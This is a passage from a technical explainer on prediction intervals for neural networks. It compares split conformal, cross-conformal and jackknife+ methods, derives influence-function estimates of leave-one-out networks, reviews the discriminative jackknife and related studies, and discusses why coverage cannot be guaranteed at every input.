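Split conformal intervals were sometimes about as wide as jackknife+ intervals and sometimes much wider. The method was at a disadvantage because the samples were small and it trained on only 100 points. Barber and colleagues expect it to do well when the data set is large and the relationship to learn is simple.

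Contarino, Schubert Kabban and colleagues (2022), in *Constructing Prediction Intervals with Neural Networks*, ran a broader comparison of 20 algorithms on 11 data sets. Ten were tables of numbers, and the eleventh contained images of rotated digits, for which the network had to predict the angle. The target coverage was 95%. They repeated each test ten times with 100 new test points. The table gives the average widths for three of the algorithms, in the units of each outcome:

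| Data set | Points | Split conformal | Cross-conformal, 5 folds | Cross-conformal, 20 folds | Split compared with 20 folds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yacht hydrodynamics | 308 | 6.38 | 4.39 | 3.99 | +60% |
| Boston housing | 506 | 13.4 | 12.7 | 12.7 | +6% |
| Energy efficiency | 768 | 3.48 | 2.16 | 2.16 | +61% |
| Concrete strength | 1,030 | 24.9 | 23.9 | 22.4 | +11% |
| Wine quality | 1,599 | 2.63 | 2.62 | 2.61 | +1% |
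| Kinematics | 8,192 | 0.305 | 0.282 | 0.281 | +9% |
| Power plant | 9,568 | 16.1 | 16.7 | 17.3 | −7% |
| Rotated digits | 10,000 | 30.5 | 22.3 | 20.5 | +49% |
| Naval propulsion | 11,934 | 0.113 | 0.080 | 0.084 | +35% |
| Protein structure | 45,730 | 18.6 | 18.1 | 18.2 | +2% |
| Song release year | 515,345 | 65.6 | 60.9 | 58.4 | +12% |

Cross-conformal prediction with 20 folds gave narrower intervals than split conformal prediction on ten of the eleven data sets. It also covered more outcomes, 96.5% on average compared with 94.5%. Its interval widths varied less across repetitions, by about 0.3 on the yacht data compared with 2.0 for split conformal prediction.

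Five folds did almost as well as 20. The interval widths differed by at most about 10%, and the 5-fold intervals were narrower on three data sets. These differences are partly due to chance. On the rotated digits, for example, the average width was 30.5 with 10 folds, far above the widths with 5 and 20 folds.

Training more networks did not reliably give better intervals. Full conformal prediction trained 10,001 networks per repetition, but its intervals were narrower than those from 20 folds on only four data sets. A bootstrap method that assumes normal errors used 1,000 networks. Its intervals covered about 98% of outcomes on average, well above the target, and were wider than those from 20 folds on every data set.

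Contarino and colleagues concluded that cross-conformal prediction offered the best balance between interval quality and training compute. They suggested a small number of folds when resources are limited and about 20 otherwise. The methods they described did not include exact leave-one-out retraining, so the study does not show how much n training runs would help. The small difference between 5 and 20 folds suggests the gain would often be modest. Their split conformal method held out half the data even with half a million points, when a much smaller calibration set would have been enough.

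*Uncertainty-Aware Prediction of Parkinson's Disease Medication Needs* (2025) applied both 5-fold CV+ and the jackknife+-after-bootstrap to patient data. According to the paper, CV+ intervals can be wider than necessary, and the overlap between leave-one-out models may make the bootstrap intervals less stable on small data sets.

### Choosing a design

The choice depends mainly on how many training runs the user can afford and how much of the data a calibration set would take up. The limits in this table are approximate:

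| Situation | Design | Training runs |
|---|---|---|
| The user already averages 20 or more bagged networks | Jackknife+-after-bootstrap | None beyond the ensemble |
| Up to about 1,000 points, and n runs are affordable | Jackknife+ | n |
| Up to about 10,000 points, and n runs are too expensive | CV+ with 5 to 20 folds | 5 to 20 |
| More than about 10,000 points | Split conformal with 1,000 points held out | 1 |
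| Only one run is affordable | Split conformal | 1 |

The limit is 10,000 points because holding out 1,000 of them leaves 9,000 for training, as many as each network has in 10-fold CV+. Switching to CV+ would then take nine more runs, barely improve the accuracy of the individual networks, and lower the guaranteed coverage from 90% to about 80%. With 50,000 points, holding out 1,000 would widen the interval by only about 0.5% under the earlier assumptions about model error. With 2,000 points, holding out 1,000 would use half the data and widen the interval by about 22%, so CV+ is the better choice if the user can train several networks.

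Split conformal prediction guarantees 90% coverage at any of these sizes. If there are too few points to hold any out, the jackknife-minmax gives the same guarantee, as do the jackknife+ and CV+ with a smaller α.

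## Estimating the retrained networks with influence functions

CV+ and the bootstrap save computation by training fewer networks. Another approach is to train only the full network and then estimate what each leave-one-out network would have predicted. In linear regression, this estimate is exact.

### The leverage shortcut

The earlier formula for least squares and ridge regression divides the ordinary residual by 1 − hᵢ, where the leverage hᵢ is how much the prediction for point i rises when that point's outcome rises by 1.

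To see why this gives the leave-one-out residual, replace the outcome Yᵢ with μ̂₋ᵢ(Xᵢ), the prediction of the model that never saw point i, and refit on all n points. The result is μ̂₋ᵢ again, because that model already fits the other points best and has no error on the altered one. Lowering the i-th outcome by Dᵢ = Yᵢ − μ̂₋ᵢ(Xᵢ) therefore lowers the prediction at Xᵢ from μ̂(Xᵢ) to μ̂₋ᵢ(Xᵢ). By the definition of leverage, this drop equals hᵢDᵢ. The rest of Dᵢ is the ordinary residual eᵢ = Yᵢ − μ̂(Xᵢ), so

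eᵢ = (1 − hᵢ) Dᵢ

If we fit a straight line through the origin to three points with inputs 1, 2 and 3 and outcomes 1, 2 and 4, the least-squares slope is 17/14, or about 1.21.

| Input | Outcome | Prediction | Residual eᵢ | Leverage hᵢ | Leave-one-out error Dᵢ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.21 | −0.21 | 0.07 | −0.23 |
| 2 | 2 | 2.43 | −0.43 | 0.29 | −0.60 |
| 3 | 4 | 3.64 | 0.36 | 0.64 | 1.00 |

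Refitting without the third point confirms the last row. The slope becomes 1, the prediction at input 3 becomes 3, and the error is 1.

The same argument gives the leave-one-out predictions at a new input x. If hᵢ(x) is the amount by which the prediction at x rises when the i-th outcome rises by 1, then

μ̂₋ᵢ(x) = μ̂(x) − hᵢ(x) Dᵢ

Hatstatt and colleagues use equivalent formulas for polynomial models. In one of their tests, with 200 training points and 56 coefficients, the jackknife+ intervals achieved their guaranteed coverage.

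In least squares the leverages add up to the number of coefficients, so they average p/n for p coefficients and n points. When p reaches n, the model normally fits every point exactly. Each residual is then 0 and each leverage is 1, which turns the formula into 0/0. Shen, Song and colleagues (2023), in *Benign Overfitting Beyond Prediction*, give a replacement for the solution with the smallest coefficients. If X is the matrix of inputs, y the vector of outcomes and G = (XXᵀ)⁻¹, then

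Dᵢ = (Gy)ᵢ / Gᵢᵢ

This still takes a single matrix inversion, and the errors are generally not zero even though every training residual is.

### Why the last layer is not enough

The earlier layers of a regression network turn the input into a list of numbers called features, and the last layer is usually a linear model that takes their weighted sum. A user could treat the features as fixed and apply the leverage shortcut to the last layer alone. This would show how the last layer changes without point i, but the earlier layers would still have been trained on that point's outcome.

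Suppose training has produced a feature that equals the outcome at every training point. The last layer gives this feature a weight of 1 and ignores the others. Removing point i doesn't change these weights, because the feature still fits the remaining points perfectly. If there are fewer features than points and no leverage is 1, the shortcut gives 0/(1 − hᵢ) = 0 for every point and the interval has zero width. A network trained from scratch without point i would learn its features without using Yᵢ. Real features are rarely this extreme, but the shortcut still tends to make the residuals too small.

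Hatstatt and colleagues met a similar obstacle with sparse polynomial models, in which an algorithm uses the data to choose the terms. The shortcut treats the chosen terms as fixed, but removing a point could change which terms are chosen, so they had to modify the method. With a network, the user can learn the features on one part of the data and apply the shortcut to a last layer fitted on the other part. This keeps the jackknife+ guarantee but leaves fewer points for learning the features.

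### Deriving the influence estimate

Influence functions estimate how all the weights, including those in the earlier layers, would change if the network were retrained without one training point. Statisticians developed the idea in the 1970s, and *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) applied it to neural networks to find the training points that most affected a prediction.

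Let θ be the list of all p weights and f(x; θ) the network's prediction. Let ℓᵢ(θ) be the loss on point i, for example half the squared error, and let L(θ) be the average loss over all n points. The trained weights θ̂ minimise L. Now give point i a little extra weight ε and let θ̂(ε) be the weights that minimise L + εℓᵢ. Setting ε = 0 gives the full network, and ε = −1/n removes the point. The derivation has four steps:

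1. At a minimum, the gradient (the vector of first derivatives, written ∇) is zero, so ∇L(θ̂(ε)) + ε∇ℓᵢ(θ̂(ε)) = 0.
2. Write Δ = θ̂(ε) − θ̂ for the change in the weights. A first-order Taylor expansion around θ̂ gives ∇L(θ̂) + HΔ + ε∇ℓᵢ(θ̂) + ε∇²ℓᵢ(θ̂)Δ ≈ 0. Here ∇²ℓᵢ is the matrix of second derivatives of ℓᵢ, and H is the same matrix for L, known as the Hessian.
3. The first term is zero because θ̂ minimises L. The last term multiplies two small quantities, so we drop it. This leaves Δ ≈ −εH⁻¹∇ℓᵢ(θ̂).
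4. Setting ε = −1/n gives the estimate for the leave-one-out network:

θ̂₋ᵢ ≈ θ̂ + (1/n) H⁻¹∇ℓᵢ(θ̂)

The derivative −H⁻¹∇ℓᵢ(θ̂) is the influence function. The gradient ∇ℓᵢ points in the direction that raises the loss on the omitted point fastest, and the Hessian H measures how strongly the average loss curves in each direction. In directions where the average loss is nearly flat, the other points constrain the weights only weakly, so removing point i moves the weights further.

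With half the squared error as the loss, ∇ℓᵢ equals −eᵢ∇f(Xᵢ; θ̂). Expanding the prediction at Xᵢ to first order then gives

Dᵢ ≈ eᵢ (1 + hᵢ), where hᵢ = (1/n) ∇f(Xᵢ; θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇f(Xᵢ; θ̂)

In linear regression, this hᵢ is the ordinary leverage. The exact leave-one-out residual is eᵢ/(1 − hᵢ), which equals eᵢ(1 + hᵢ + hᵢ² + …). The influence estimate keeps the first two terms of this series, and a second-order estimate adds the third term. For the third point in the example, the first-order estimate is 0.59 and the second-order estimate is 0.73, while the true value is 1.00.

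In general, the estimate of order m is too small by a fraction hᵢ^(m+1). With a leverage of 0.1, the shortfall is 1% at first order and 0.1% at second order. With a leverage of 0.9, the shortfalls are 81% and 73%.

If the network fits point i perfectly, eᵢ is zero and so is the gradient ∇ℓᵢ. The influence estimate then leaves the weights unchanged, and higher-order terms do not help, because θ̂ still minimises the loss on the remaining points. Warm starts fail on such networks for the same reason.

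### Working with the Hessian

A network with 25 million weights has a Hessian H with 625 trillion entries, far too many to store or invert. Koh and Liang avoid this by using Hessian-vector products. The product Hv is the rate at which the gradient changes as the weights move in the direction v, and software can compute it in about the time it takes to compute a gradient, without forming H.

Two standard methods use these products to find H⁻¹v. The method of conjugate gradients searches for the vector t that minimises ½tᵀHt − vᵀt, which is the solution of Ht = v. Each step requires a pass through all the data. The other method starts from v and repeats the update

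new estimate = v + (I − H) × old estimate

where I is the identity matrix. If H were the single number 0.5 and v were 1, the estimates would be 1, 1.5, 1.75 and so on, approaching the correct value of 2. Replacing H at each step with the Hessian for one random training point, or a small batch, makes the updates cheap but noisy, so Koh and Liang average several repetitions. The user also has to scale the loss so that the updates converge.

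A network's Hessian H often has no usable inverse. The loss may be flat in some directions, and may curve downwards in others if training stopped early. The usual remedy is damping, which replaces H with H + λI for a small positive λ. A related remedy is to use the Gauss-Newton Hessian, an approximation to H that has no negative eigenvalues for the usual losses.

Damping can also shrink the estimated residuals. In the three-point example, damping equal to the Hessian halves the third point's leverage to 0.32 and lowers the first-order estimate of its leave-one-out residual from 0.59 to 0.47. A λ chosen for numerical reasons can therefore narrow the prediction interval.

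The jackknife needs H⁻¹∇ℓᵢ for every training point, so the user must solve n of these problems. To get the predictions at a new input, the user can store all n solutions, which takes as much space as n networks, or solve one more problem, for H⁻¹∇f(x; θ̂), and multiply the result by each training gradient. Koh and Liang use the second approach to estimate changes in the loss on test points.

### The discriminative jackknife

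Alaa and van der Schaar (2020), in *Discriminative Jackknife*, used influence functions to build prediction intervals for neural networks:

1. Train the full network.
2. For each training point, estimate the leave-one-out weights with influence functions up to order m.
3. Put these weights into the network and record its absolute error on the omitted point.
4. At a new input, compute the predictions of all n estimated networks.
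5. Combine the predictions and residuals as in the jackknife+.

The intervals would be the same as those of the jackknife+ if the estimated weights were exact. The paper takes the full network's prediction, subtracts a local change vᵢ(x), and then adds or subtracts a residual. Since vᵢ(x) is the full network's prediction minus that of the i-th estimated network, this is equivalent to adding the residual to the i-th estimated network's prediction or subtracting it, as the jackknife+ does with the retrained networks.

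With Iᵢ⁽¹⁾ for the influence function and Iᵢ⁽²⁾ for the second derivative of the weights with respect to ε, the second-order estimate is

θ̂₋ᵢ ≈ θ̂ − (1/n) Iᵢ⁽¹⁾ + (1/(2n²)) Iᵢ⁽²⁾, with Iᵢ⁽²⁾ ≈ −2H⁻¹ ∇²ℓᵢ Iᵢ⁽¹⁾

Removing a point also changes the Hessian, and the second-order term accounts for this. The formula for Iᵢ⁽²⁾ leaves out a part that involves third derivatives of the loss.

The paper has two errors that would affect an implementation. Its algorithm subtracts the second-order term, which should be added, as it is in the appendix. With the wrong sign, the estimate for the third point in the example would be 0.44, worse than the first-order estimate of 0.59. The main text also defines the Hessian as a sum over the training points, but the factor 1/n requires the average. Using the sum would make the first-order correction n times too small, so the leave-one-out residuals would hardly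 differ from the training residuals.

The computing time grows in proportion to n × p × m. Alaa and van der Schaar say the method's key limitation is that it doesn't scale, and they consider it suitable only for relatively small networks or data sets.

#### Experiments

Alaa and van der Schaar trained a two-layer network with 100 hidden units on four data sets. They used 80% of each set for training and the rest for testing, and set the target coverage at 90%. They compared their method with four others. Monte Carlo dropout switches off random units and measures how much the predictions vary. Probabilistic backpropagation and the Bayesian network replace fixed weights with probability distributions, and the deep ensemble trains five networks.

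The table gives the coverage, with a ranking score in brackets. The ranking score is the area under the precision-recall curve for using interval width to predict whether a test error is above or below the 90th percentile, so a perfect score is 1.

| Method | Yacht hydrodynamics | Boston housing | Energy efficiency | Kinematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discriminative jackknife | 95.9% (0.87) | 99.8% (0.80) | 98.1% (0.77) | 93.8% (0.88) |
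| Monte Carlo dropout | 100% (0.67) | 99.6% (0.86) | 100% (0.84) | 100% (0.83) |
| Probabilistic backpropagation | 70.4% (0.66) | 5.0% (0.85) | 10.1% (0.84) | 89.9% (0.82) |
| Deep ensemble | 0.0% (0.87) | 19.4% (0.62) | 23.6% (0.80) | 21.8% (0.82) |
| Bayesian network | 82.3% (0.81) | 89.0% (0.88) | – | 100% (0.89) |

The discriminative jackknife and Monte Carlo dropout both reached the target coverage on all four data sets. The ensemble's low coverage is unsurprising, because its intervals used only the variation between the five networks' predictions and left out the noise in the outcomes.

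The jackknife's coverage was well above 90%, so its intervals were wider than necessary. In the experiments by Barber and colleagues, the exact jackknife+ had coverage very close to 90%. A coverage of 99.8% therefore suggests that the estimated networks behaved differently from retrained ones, although the data sets and networks also differed. Alaa and van der Schaar did not run the exact jackknife+ for comparison, even though the yacht data set has only 308 points. They also left out split conformal prediction, the natural competitor with a coverage guarantee.

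One experiment tested the effect of the second-order term on simulated data, in which the outcome was the cube of a single input plus noise. With first-order estimates, the intervals had the same width everywhere. Adding the second-order term made them wider far from zero, where there were few training points.

#### What the theorem covers

The paper proves that the discriminative jackknife covers at least 1 − 2α of new outcomes for any model, but only in the limit as m goes to infinity. The experiments used second-order terms, so the theorem does not apply to the intervals in the table. Alaa and van der Schaar say that two terms were accurate enough in practice.

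The proof assumes that the infinite expansion recovers the retrained weights exactly, then applies the jackknife+ guarantee of Barber and colleagues. This assumption requires all the influence functions to exist and the series to converge. In linear regression the series converges whenever the leverage is below 1, but convergence is not enough for a network, whose loss can have many minima. The expansion starts at the full network's minimum, and that minimum may depend on the omitted point. Training from scratch without the point could lead to a different minimum, and the jackknife+ guarantee applies to networks trained that way.

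### What influence functions estimate in a network

The jackknife needs the effect of removing each training point in turn and retraining from scratch. Early tests of influence functions looked encouraging. Koh and Liang found a correlation of 0.86 between predicted and actual changes in a test loss for an image classifier with 2,616 weights. But they removed only the 100 points with the largest predicted influence and continued training from the full network's weights each time.

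Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, examined the difference systematically. They divided the gap between influence estimates and actual retraining into five parts, each the difference between two successive versions of the leave-one-out network:

| Source | What changes | Concrete strength | Energy efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-start gap | Training starts from the full network's weights instead of the original starting weights | 0.079 | 0.016 |
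| Proximity gap | A penalty, equivalent to damping, keeps the weights close to the full network's | 0.002 | 0.001 |
| Non-convergence gap | The objective no longer rewards further improvement on the remaining points | 0.082 | 0.016 |
| Linearisation error | A Taylor expansion replaces the solution of this new problem | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Solver error | An approximate method computes the inverse Hessian product | 0.001 | 0.000 |

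Each number is the average distance between two versions' predictions over the training inputs, in standard deviations of the outcome. The networks have two hidden layers of 128 units. The first and third sources account for nearly all of the difference. The Taylor expansion and the solver add very little, so better solvers or more terms in the expansion would not bring the estimates much closer to retraining.

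The non-convergence gap arises because most networks stop training before they reach a minimum. The average gradient ∇L(θ̂) is then not zero, so step 3 of the derivation fails. Any further training changes the network even if no point is left out.

What influence functions do approximate is the solution of another problem, which Bae and colleagues call the proximal Bregman response function. For half the squared error, it chooses the weights θ that minimise

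(1/n) Σⱼ ½[f(Xⱼ; θ) − f(Xⱼ; θ̂)]² − (1/n) ½[Yᵢ − f(Xᵢ; θ)]² + (λ/2) ‖θ − θ̂‖²

The first term keeps the predictions on the training inputs close to the full network's, the second rewards a larger error on the omitted point, and the third keeps the weights from moving far. The solution is the full network with the omitted point partly unlearned and as little else changed as possible.

#### Correlations with retraining

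Bae and colleagues removed 20 random training points, one at a time, from networks that classify handwritten digits (the MNIST data set). They compared the change in test loss that influence functions predicted with the change after retraining from scratch, after retraining from the full network's weights, and in the substitute problem. The retraining runs from scratch used the original starting weights and, at first, the original batch order, which limits seed noise. The Pearson correlations were:

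| Network | From scratch | From the trained weights | Substitute problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

The multilayer perceptron has only fully connected layers, and the other four are convolutional networks, a type designed for images. With only 20 removed points, chance can easily produce correlations of 0.4 in either direction, so the signs in the first two columns mean little. The paper's appendix lists −0.10 instead of −0.55 for the perceptron. The high values in the last column are much too large to be due to chance.

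The two regression networks gave similar results. Their correlations with retraining from scratch were −0.11 for concrete strength and 0.03 for energy efficiency, compared with 0.93 and 0.97 for the substitute problem.

This comparison is somewhat harsher than a jackknife user needs. The retrained networks ran for one and a half times as many passes through the data as the full network, so their losses also reflect longer training. To correct for this, Bae and colleagues continued training the full network twice, once with all the data and once without the point, and took the difference. The correlation between this difference and the influence estimates (here computed with the ordinary Hessian) rose from 0.24 to 0.52 for concrete strength and from 0.44 to 0.92 for energy efficiency. These runs still started from the trained weights, so they do not show that influence functions can predict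 the results of training from scratch.

Some training choices bring the estimates closer to the results of retraining. A stronger penalty on the weights reduced all five sources of error, and longer training reduced the non-convergence gap. For logistic regression with such a penalty, the error from every source was zero to three decimal places.

### What this means for residuals and intervals

Bae and colleagues measured changes in predictions and in test loss but did not build prediction intervals, so their results do not show how coverage would change. A jackknife interval also needs only a realistic distribution of residuals and, for the jackknife+, reasonable predictions at the new input, which is a weaker requirement than a correct ranking of the training points.

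If removing a point barely changes the predictions, even a poor estimate of the change does little harm. For energy efficiency, the five gaps add up to 0.033 standard deviations, so an influence estimate differs from retraining by at most that much on average. For concrete strength, the limit is 0.164. Suppose the true leave-one-out errors for concrete strength have a standard deviation of 0.3, and the estimated networks' predictions are off by 0.164 in a direction unrelated to those errors. The standard deviation of the estimated errors would then be √(0.3² + 0.164²), or about 0.34, which would make a jackknife interval about 14% too wide.

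But these averages cover all the training inputs, whereas the residual depends on the prediction at the omitted point, where the change is usually largest. The full network was trained on that point's outcome, so if the estimate removes only part of the outcome's effect, the prediction stays too close to the outcome and the residual is too small.

With a Gauss-Newton Hessian and squared error, the leverage hᵢ cannot exceed 1, so a first-order estimate of the residual is at most twice the training residual, and a second-order estimate is at most three times as large, as long as the network's predictions change roughly linearly with its weights. If a network's errors are typically 0.05 on training points and 1 on new points, the second-order residuals would typically be at most 0.15, and the jackknife intervals would miss most new outcomes. A user can check for this problem by comparing the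 training error with the error on a small validation set before computing any influence functions.

The ordinary Hessian does not impose this limit. If the loss is nearly flat in some direction and the damping is weak, the estimated weights can move much too far, which makes the predictions erratic and the intervals too wide. This could explain why the discriminative jackknife covered up to 99.8% of outcomes, but Alaa and van der Schaar did not compare their estimated networks with retrained ones.

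The user can check the estimates directly by retraining the network without each of, say, 50 randomly chosen points and comparing the exact residuals with the estimated ones. If the user treats the other n − 50 points as a fixed part of the training procedure, the jackknife+ also applies directly to the 50 chosen points as a smaller data set. With exchangeable data and symmetric training, the resulting intervals have the usual 1 − 2α guarantee. Each network still trains on n − 1 points, and the method needs 50 training runs instead of n. But the ends of the interval then depend on only 50 residuals, so they vary more from one data set to another.

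### A guarantee for convex models

The problems with multiple minima disappear if the loss is convex and has a single minimum. *Accelerating Conformal Prediction via Approximate Leave-One-Out*, a 2026 paper by Cong and Liu, proves that approximate jackknife+ intervals then keep their coverage in large samples. It uses a more accurate estimate than the ordinary influence function:

θ̂₋ᵢ ≈ θ̂ + (1/n) H⁻¹∇ℓᵢ(θ̂) / (1 − hᵢ)

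Here ℓᵢ is the loss on point i without the penalty, H includes the penalty, and hᵢ is the point's leverage, adjusted for the curvature of its loss. The denominator comes from removing the point's contribution to the Hessian. For least squares and ridge regression the formula is exact, so it gives the correct error of 1.00 for the third point in the example. For other convex losses it is one Newton step, which approximates the loss by a quadratic and moves to that quadratic's minimum.

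The theorems need the following assumptions:

- The prediction depends on a weighted sum of the features, and the outcome is related to the features only through such a sum.
- The loss and the penalty are convex and smooth, and the penalty includes a ridge term.
- The features are normally distributed. They may be correlated, but no combination of them may have a variance of a different order from the rest.
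- The number of points and the number of features grow in proportion to each other.
- The outcome has no sharp concentrations of probability.

Under these conditions, the largest error among the n approximate predictions at a new input shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√p, apart from logarithmic factors. If no value in a list changes by more than some amount, neither does the k-th smallest value, so the endpoints of the approximate interval converge to those of the exact one. The jackknife+ then has coverage of at least 1 − 2α minus a term that goes to zero, and the minmax has coverage of at least 1 − α minus such a term. These guarantees hold only in the limit, while those of the exact methods hold at every sample size.

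Cong and Liu tested linear models with a penalty that mixes ridge with a smooth alternative, so that the leverage formula would not be exact. The simulations used 100 training points and a target of 90%, and the table shows those with the stronger of two penalties. The times are for a laptop:

| Data | Exact jackknife+ | Approximate jackknife+ | Coverage, exact | Coverage, approximate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
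| Simulated, 50 features | 0.075 s | 0.004 s | 88.0% | 88.0% |
| Simulated, 100 features | 0.109 s | 0.008 s | 89.2% | 89.3% |
| Simulated, 200 features | 0.185 s | 0.043 s | 89.7% | 89.7% |
| Concrete strength | 1.73 s | 0.065 s | 96.6% | 96.6% |
| Energy efficiency | 1.66 s | 0.051 s | 93.5% | 93.5% |

The approximate and exact intervals overlapped by more than 99.7% on average in every simulation. The approximation reduced computation about 19-fold with 50 features but only 4-fold with 200, because it inverts a matrix whose size depends on the number of features. On the two real data sets, the reductions were 27-fold and 33-fold. The approximation was slightly less accurate with a weaker penalty. With 100 features, the average width of the minmax interval was then 5.75 instead of 5.57.

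According to Cong and Liu, earlier methods that combine influence functions with conformal prediction lack rigorous control of the approximation error. These methods include one that Abad Martinez and colleagues published in 2023, which approximates full conformal prediction. The new theorems provide that control only for convex models, which excludes networks in which all layers are trained.

They are more relevant to a pretrained network whose earlier layers stay fixed and were not trained on the n training points, because fitting a new last layer with a ridge penalty is a convex problem. For logistic regression or a loss that is less sensitive to outliers, the leverage shortcut is not exact, but the Newton step can replace n separate fits. The features of a pretrained network are unlikely to be normally distributed, so the theorems would not strictly apply, but each exact fit of a last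 layer takes little compute, so the user can check the approximation on a sample of the training points.

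## How much the interval width differs between inputs

Because coverage is an average over inputs, the guarantees for the jackknife methods still hold if the intervals are much too wide at some inputs and too narrow at others.

### Two groups with different noise

Suppose the noise is normal, with standard deviation 1 for half of all inputs and 3 for the other half, and the network predicts the average outcome perfectly for every input. With a large training set and a 90% target, the jackknife pools all the absolute residuals and uses their 90th percentile, about 3.85, as the half-width at every input.

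| Group | Noise | Coverage with half-width 3.85 | Half-width that covers 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet | 1 | 99.99% | 1.64 |
| Noisy | 3 | 80% | 4.93 |

Overall coverage is 90%, but almost every miss falls in the noisy group. The jackknife+ and the minmax give the same intervals here because the leave-one-out models all make the same perfect predictions. The correct half-widths average 3.29, so intervals that adapted to the noise would also be about 15% narrower overall.

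### Why stable training makes widths nearly constant

The jackknife+ interval lies inside the minmax interval, so its width at an input x is at most

2q⁺{Rᵢ} + [maxᵢ μ̂₋ᵢ(x) − minᵢ μ̂₋ᵢ(x)]

The interval's width depends on the input x only through the spread of the leave-one-out predictions. Alaa and van der Schaar say that intervals "discriminate" if they are wider where the expected loss is larger, so intervals of constant width cannot discriminate. They give a tighter bound that replaces the spread with quantiles of the changes in the prediction when a training point is left out. That bound can fail when the large residuals and the large changes come from different training points.

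If the model is stable, so that all the leave-one-out predictions at x are within ε of the full model's, each end of the jackknife+ interval is within ε of the same end of the jackknife interval. The jackknife interval has the same width at every input, so the jackknife+ widths at two such inputs differ by at most 4ε. Stability therefore keeps the width from adapting to the input, even as it brings coverage close to the target.

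With nearest-neighbour models, jackknife+ intervals have nearly the same width at every input. If the model uses 5 neighbours and 2,000 training points, only 5 of the 2,000 leave-one-out models can differ from the full model in their prediction at x. At a 90% target, the jackknife half-width is the 1,801st smallest residual. Changing 5 values in a list moves any rank by at most 5 places, so the distance from the full model's prediction to each end of the jackknife+ interval is between the 1,796th and the 1,806th smallest residual. These bounds hold however noisy the input's neighbours are.

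The spread of the leave-one-out predictions is also a poor measure of model error. Tukey's standard error for a prediction equals √(n − 1) times the standard deviation of these n predictions, so with 200 training points they vary only about one fourteenth as much as predictions from new training sets would.

Suppose the noise has standard deviation 1 everywhere, and the prediction has a negligible standard error at most inputs but a standard error of 1 at a few unusual ones. A 90% interval at an unusual input needs a half-width of 2.33. If the residuals are unrelated to the changes in the predictions, the jackknife+ half-width at that input is about 1.65, so the interval covers only 76% of outcomes. In the network experiments of Barber and colleagues, the two intervals had similar widths, so the jackknife+ probably adapted little to the input.

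### Why no method can guarantee the target at every input

In *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) describe a doctor who gives each patient a range for how much a drug will lower their blood pressure. Ranges with 95% coverage on average could still be wrong for every patient under 25, if those patients make up no more than 5% of the total. Patients would prefer conditional coverage, which means 95% coverage for people with exactly their age, history and symptoms.

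Without assumptions about the data, no useful method can guarantee this. Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, proved it by adapting a result from Lei and Wasserman (2012), in *Distribution Free Prediction Bands*. Suppose a method has conditional coverage of at least 1 − α for every data distribution. Then at almost every input that has zero probability of occurring again, its prediction set is infinitely long with probability at least 1 − α. The argument, for a 90% target, goes roughly as follows:

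1. Take a tiny region around x that contains one in a million inputs. A sample of 1,000 training points has a 99.9% chance of containing none from this region.
2. Change the data distribution only inside the region, so that outcomes there are spread evenly over a range of length L.
3. The training data almost never reveal the change, so the method returns almost the same prediction sets in the region as before.
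4. The guarantee must also hold for the changed distribution, so the sets must contain about 90% of the range on average. Since L can be any length, their expected length cannot be finite.

For classification, the result implies that prediction sets contain on average at least a fraction 1 − α of all labels, or nine out of ten at a 90% target.

The result does not apply to inputs that recur, such as combinations of a few yes-or-no answers, because the user can then calibrate on training points with the same input. Assumptions about the data also help. Vovk notes that useful sets with conditional coverage exist for linear models with normal noise. Lei and Wasserman's prediction bands approach conditional coverage in large samples if the distribution is smooth enough.

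Barber and colleagues asked whether a method could give a weaker guarantee of at least 1 − α coverage in every group that makes up at least a share δ of the population. The trivial approach is to miss at most αδ of all outcomes, so that the miss rate in such a group is at most α even if all the misses fall there. With this approach, 95% coverage in every group that makes up at least 10% of the population requires 99.5% coverage overall. Barber and colleagues proved that no method with this guarantee can produce intervals much shorter on average than the trivial approach does.

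In the two-group example, guaranteeing 90% coverage in every half of the population requires 95% coverage overall. This raises the constant half-width to 4.93, three times the half-width needed for 90% coverage in the quiet group.

A guarantee on average coverage limits how many inputs can have poor coverage. Colombo (2026), in *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors*, uses Markov's inequality to show that if average coverage is at least 1 − α, at least a fraction 1 − δ of inputs have coverage of at least 1 − α/δ. The bound is informative only when δ is larger than α. With average coverage of at least 90%, at least half of inputs have coverage of 80% or more. The jackknife+ guarantees average coverage of only 1 − 2α, so at the same α the argument gives 60% instead of 80%.

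Colombo also gives a bound that uses the standard deviation of coverage across inputs, s. At least a share 1 − δ of inputs then have coverage of at least

1 − α − s√((1 − δ)/δ)

In the two-group example, s is about 0.10, so at least 90% of inputs have coverage of 60% or more. The Markov bound gives a minimum coverage of 0% for the same share of inputs.

### Guarantees for groups and neighbourhoods

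Calibrating each group separately can guarantee coverage within a few groups chosen in advance. Without this, a method with a 5% overall error rate could, in Vovk's example, err for 10% of men and no women, which could leave both unhappy. Lei and Wasserman partition the input space and calibrate each part separately, and call the resulting guarantee "local validity".

Leave-one-out intervals can also be computed separately for each group. The interval for a noisy input then uses only the sorted values from noisy training points, and n becomes the number of those points. If we treat the other group's points as a fixed part of the training procedure, the jackknife+ coverage guarantee of 1 − 2α holds within the group. In the two-group example, the half-widths become 1.64 and 4.93. Every model still trains on both groups, but each group needs at least 9 points for a finite 90% interval.

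Overlapping groups are harder to handle. Barber and colleagues use the largest residual quantile among all the groups that contain x. The collection of groups could be, for example, all sufficiently large balls in the input space. This method gives useful intervals if the collection is simple enough for the amount of data. But with at least 2n + 1 features, the balls are so flexible that a slightly stronger version of the guarantee again requires intervals about as wide as those from the trivial approach.

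Lee and Ren (2025), in *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control*, review other compromises, such as guaranteeing coverage under several weightings of the inputs or around a randomly shifted copy of the new input. Their own method controls an average of the miss rates over many neighbourhoods, usually the root mean square, which gives high rates more weight. If the root mean square is at most 10%, no more than a quarter of the neighbourhoods can have a miss rate of 20% or more, compared with up to half if only the ordinary average is at most 10%.

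### Making the width follow the noise

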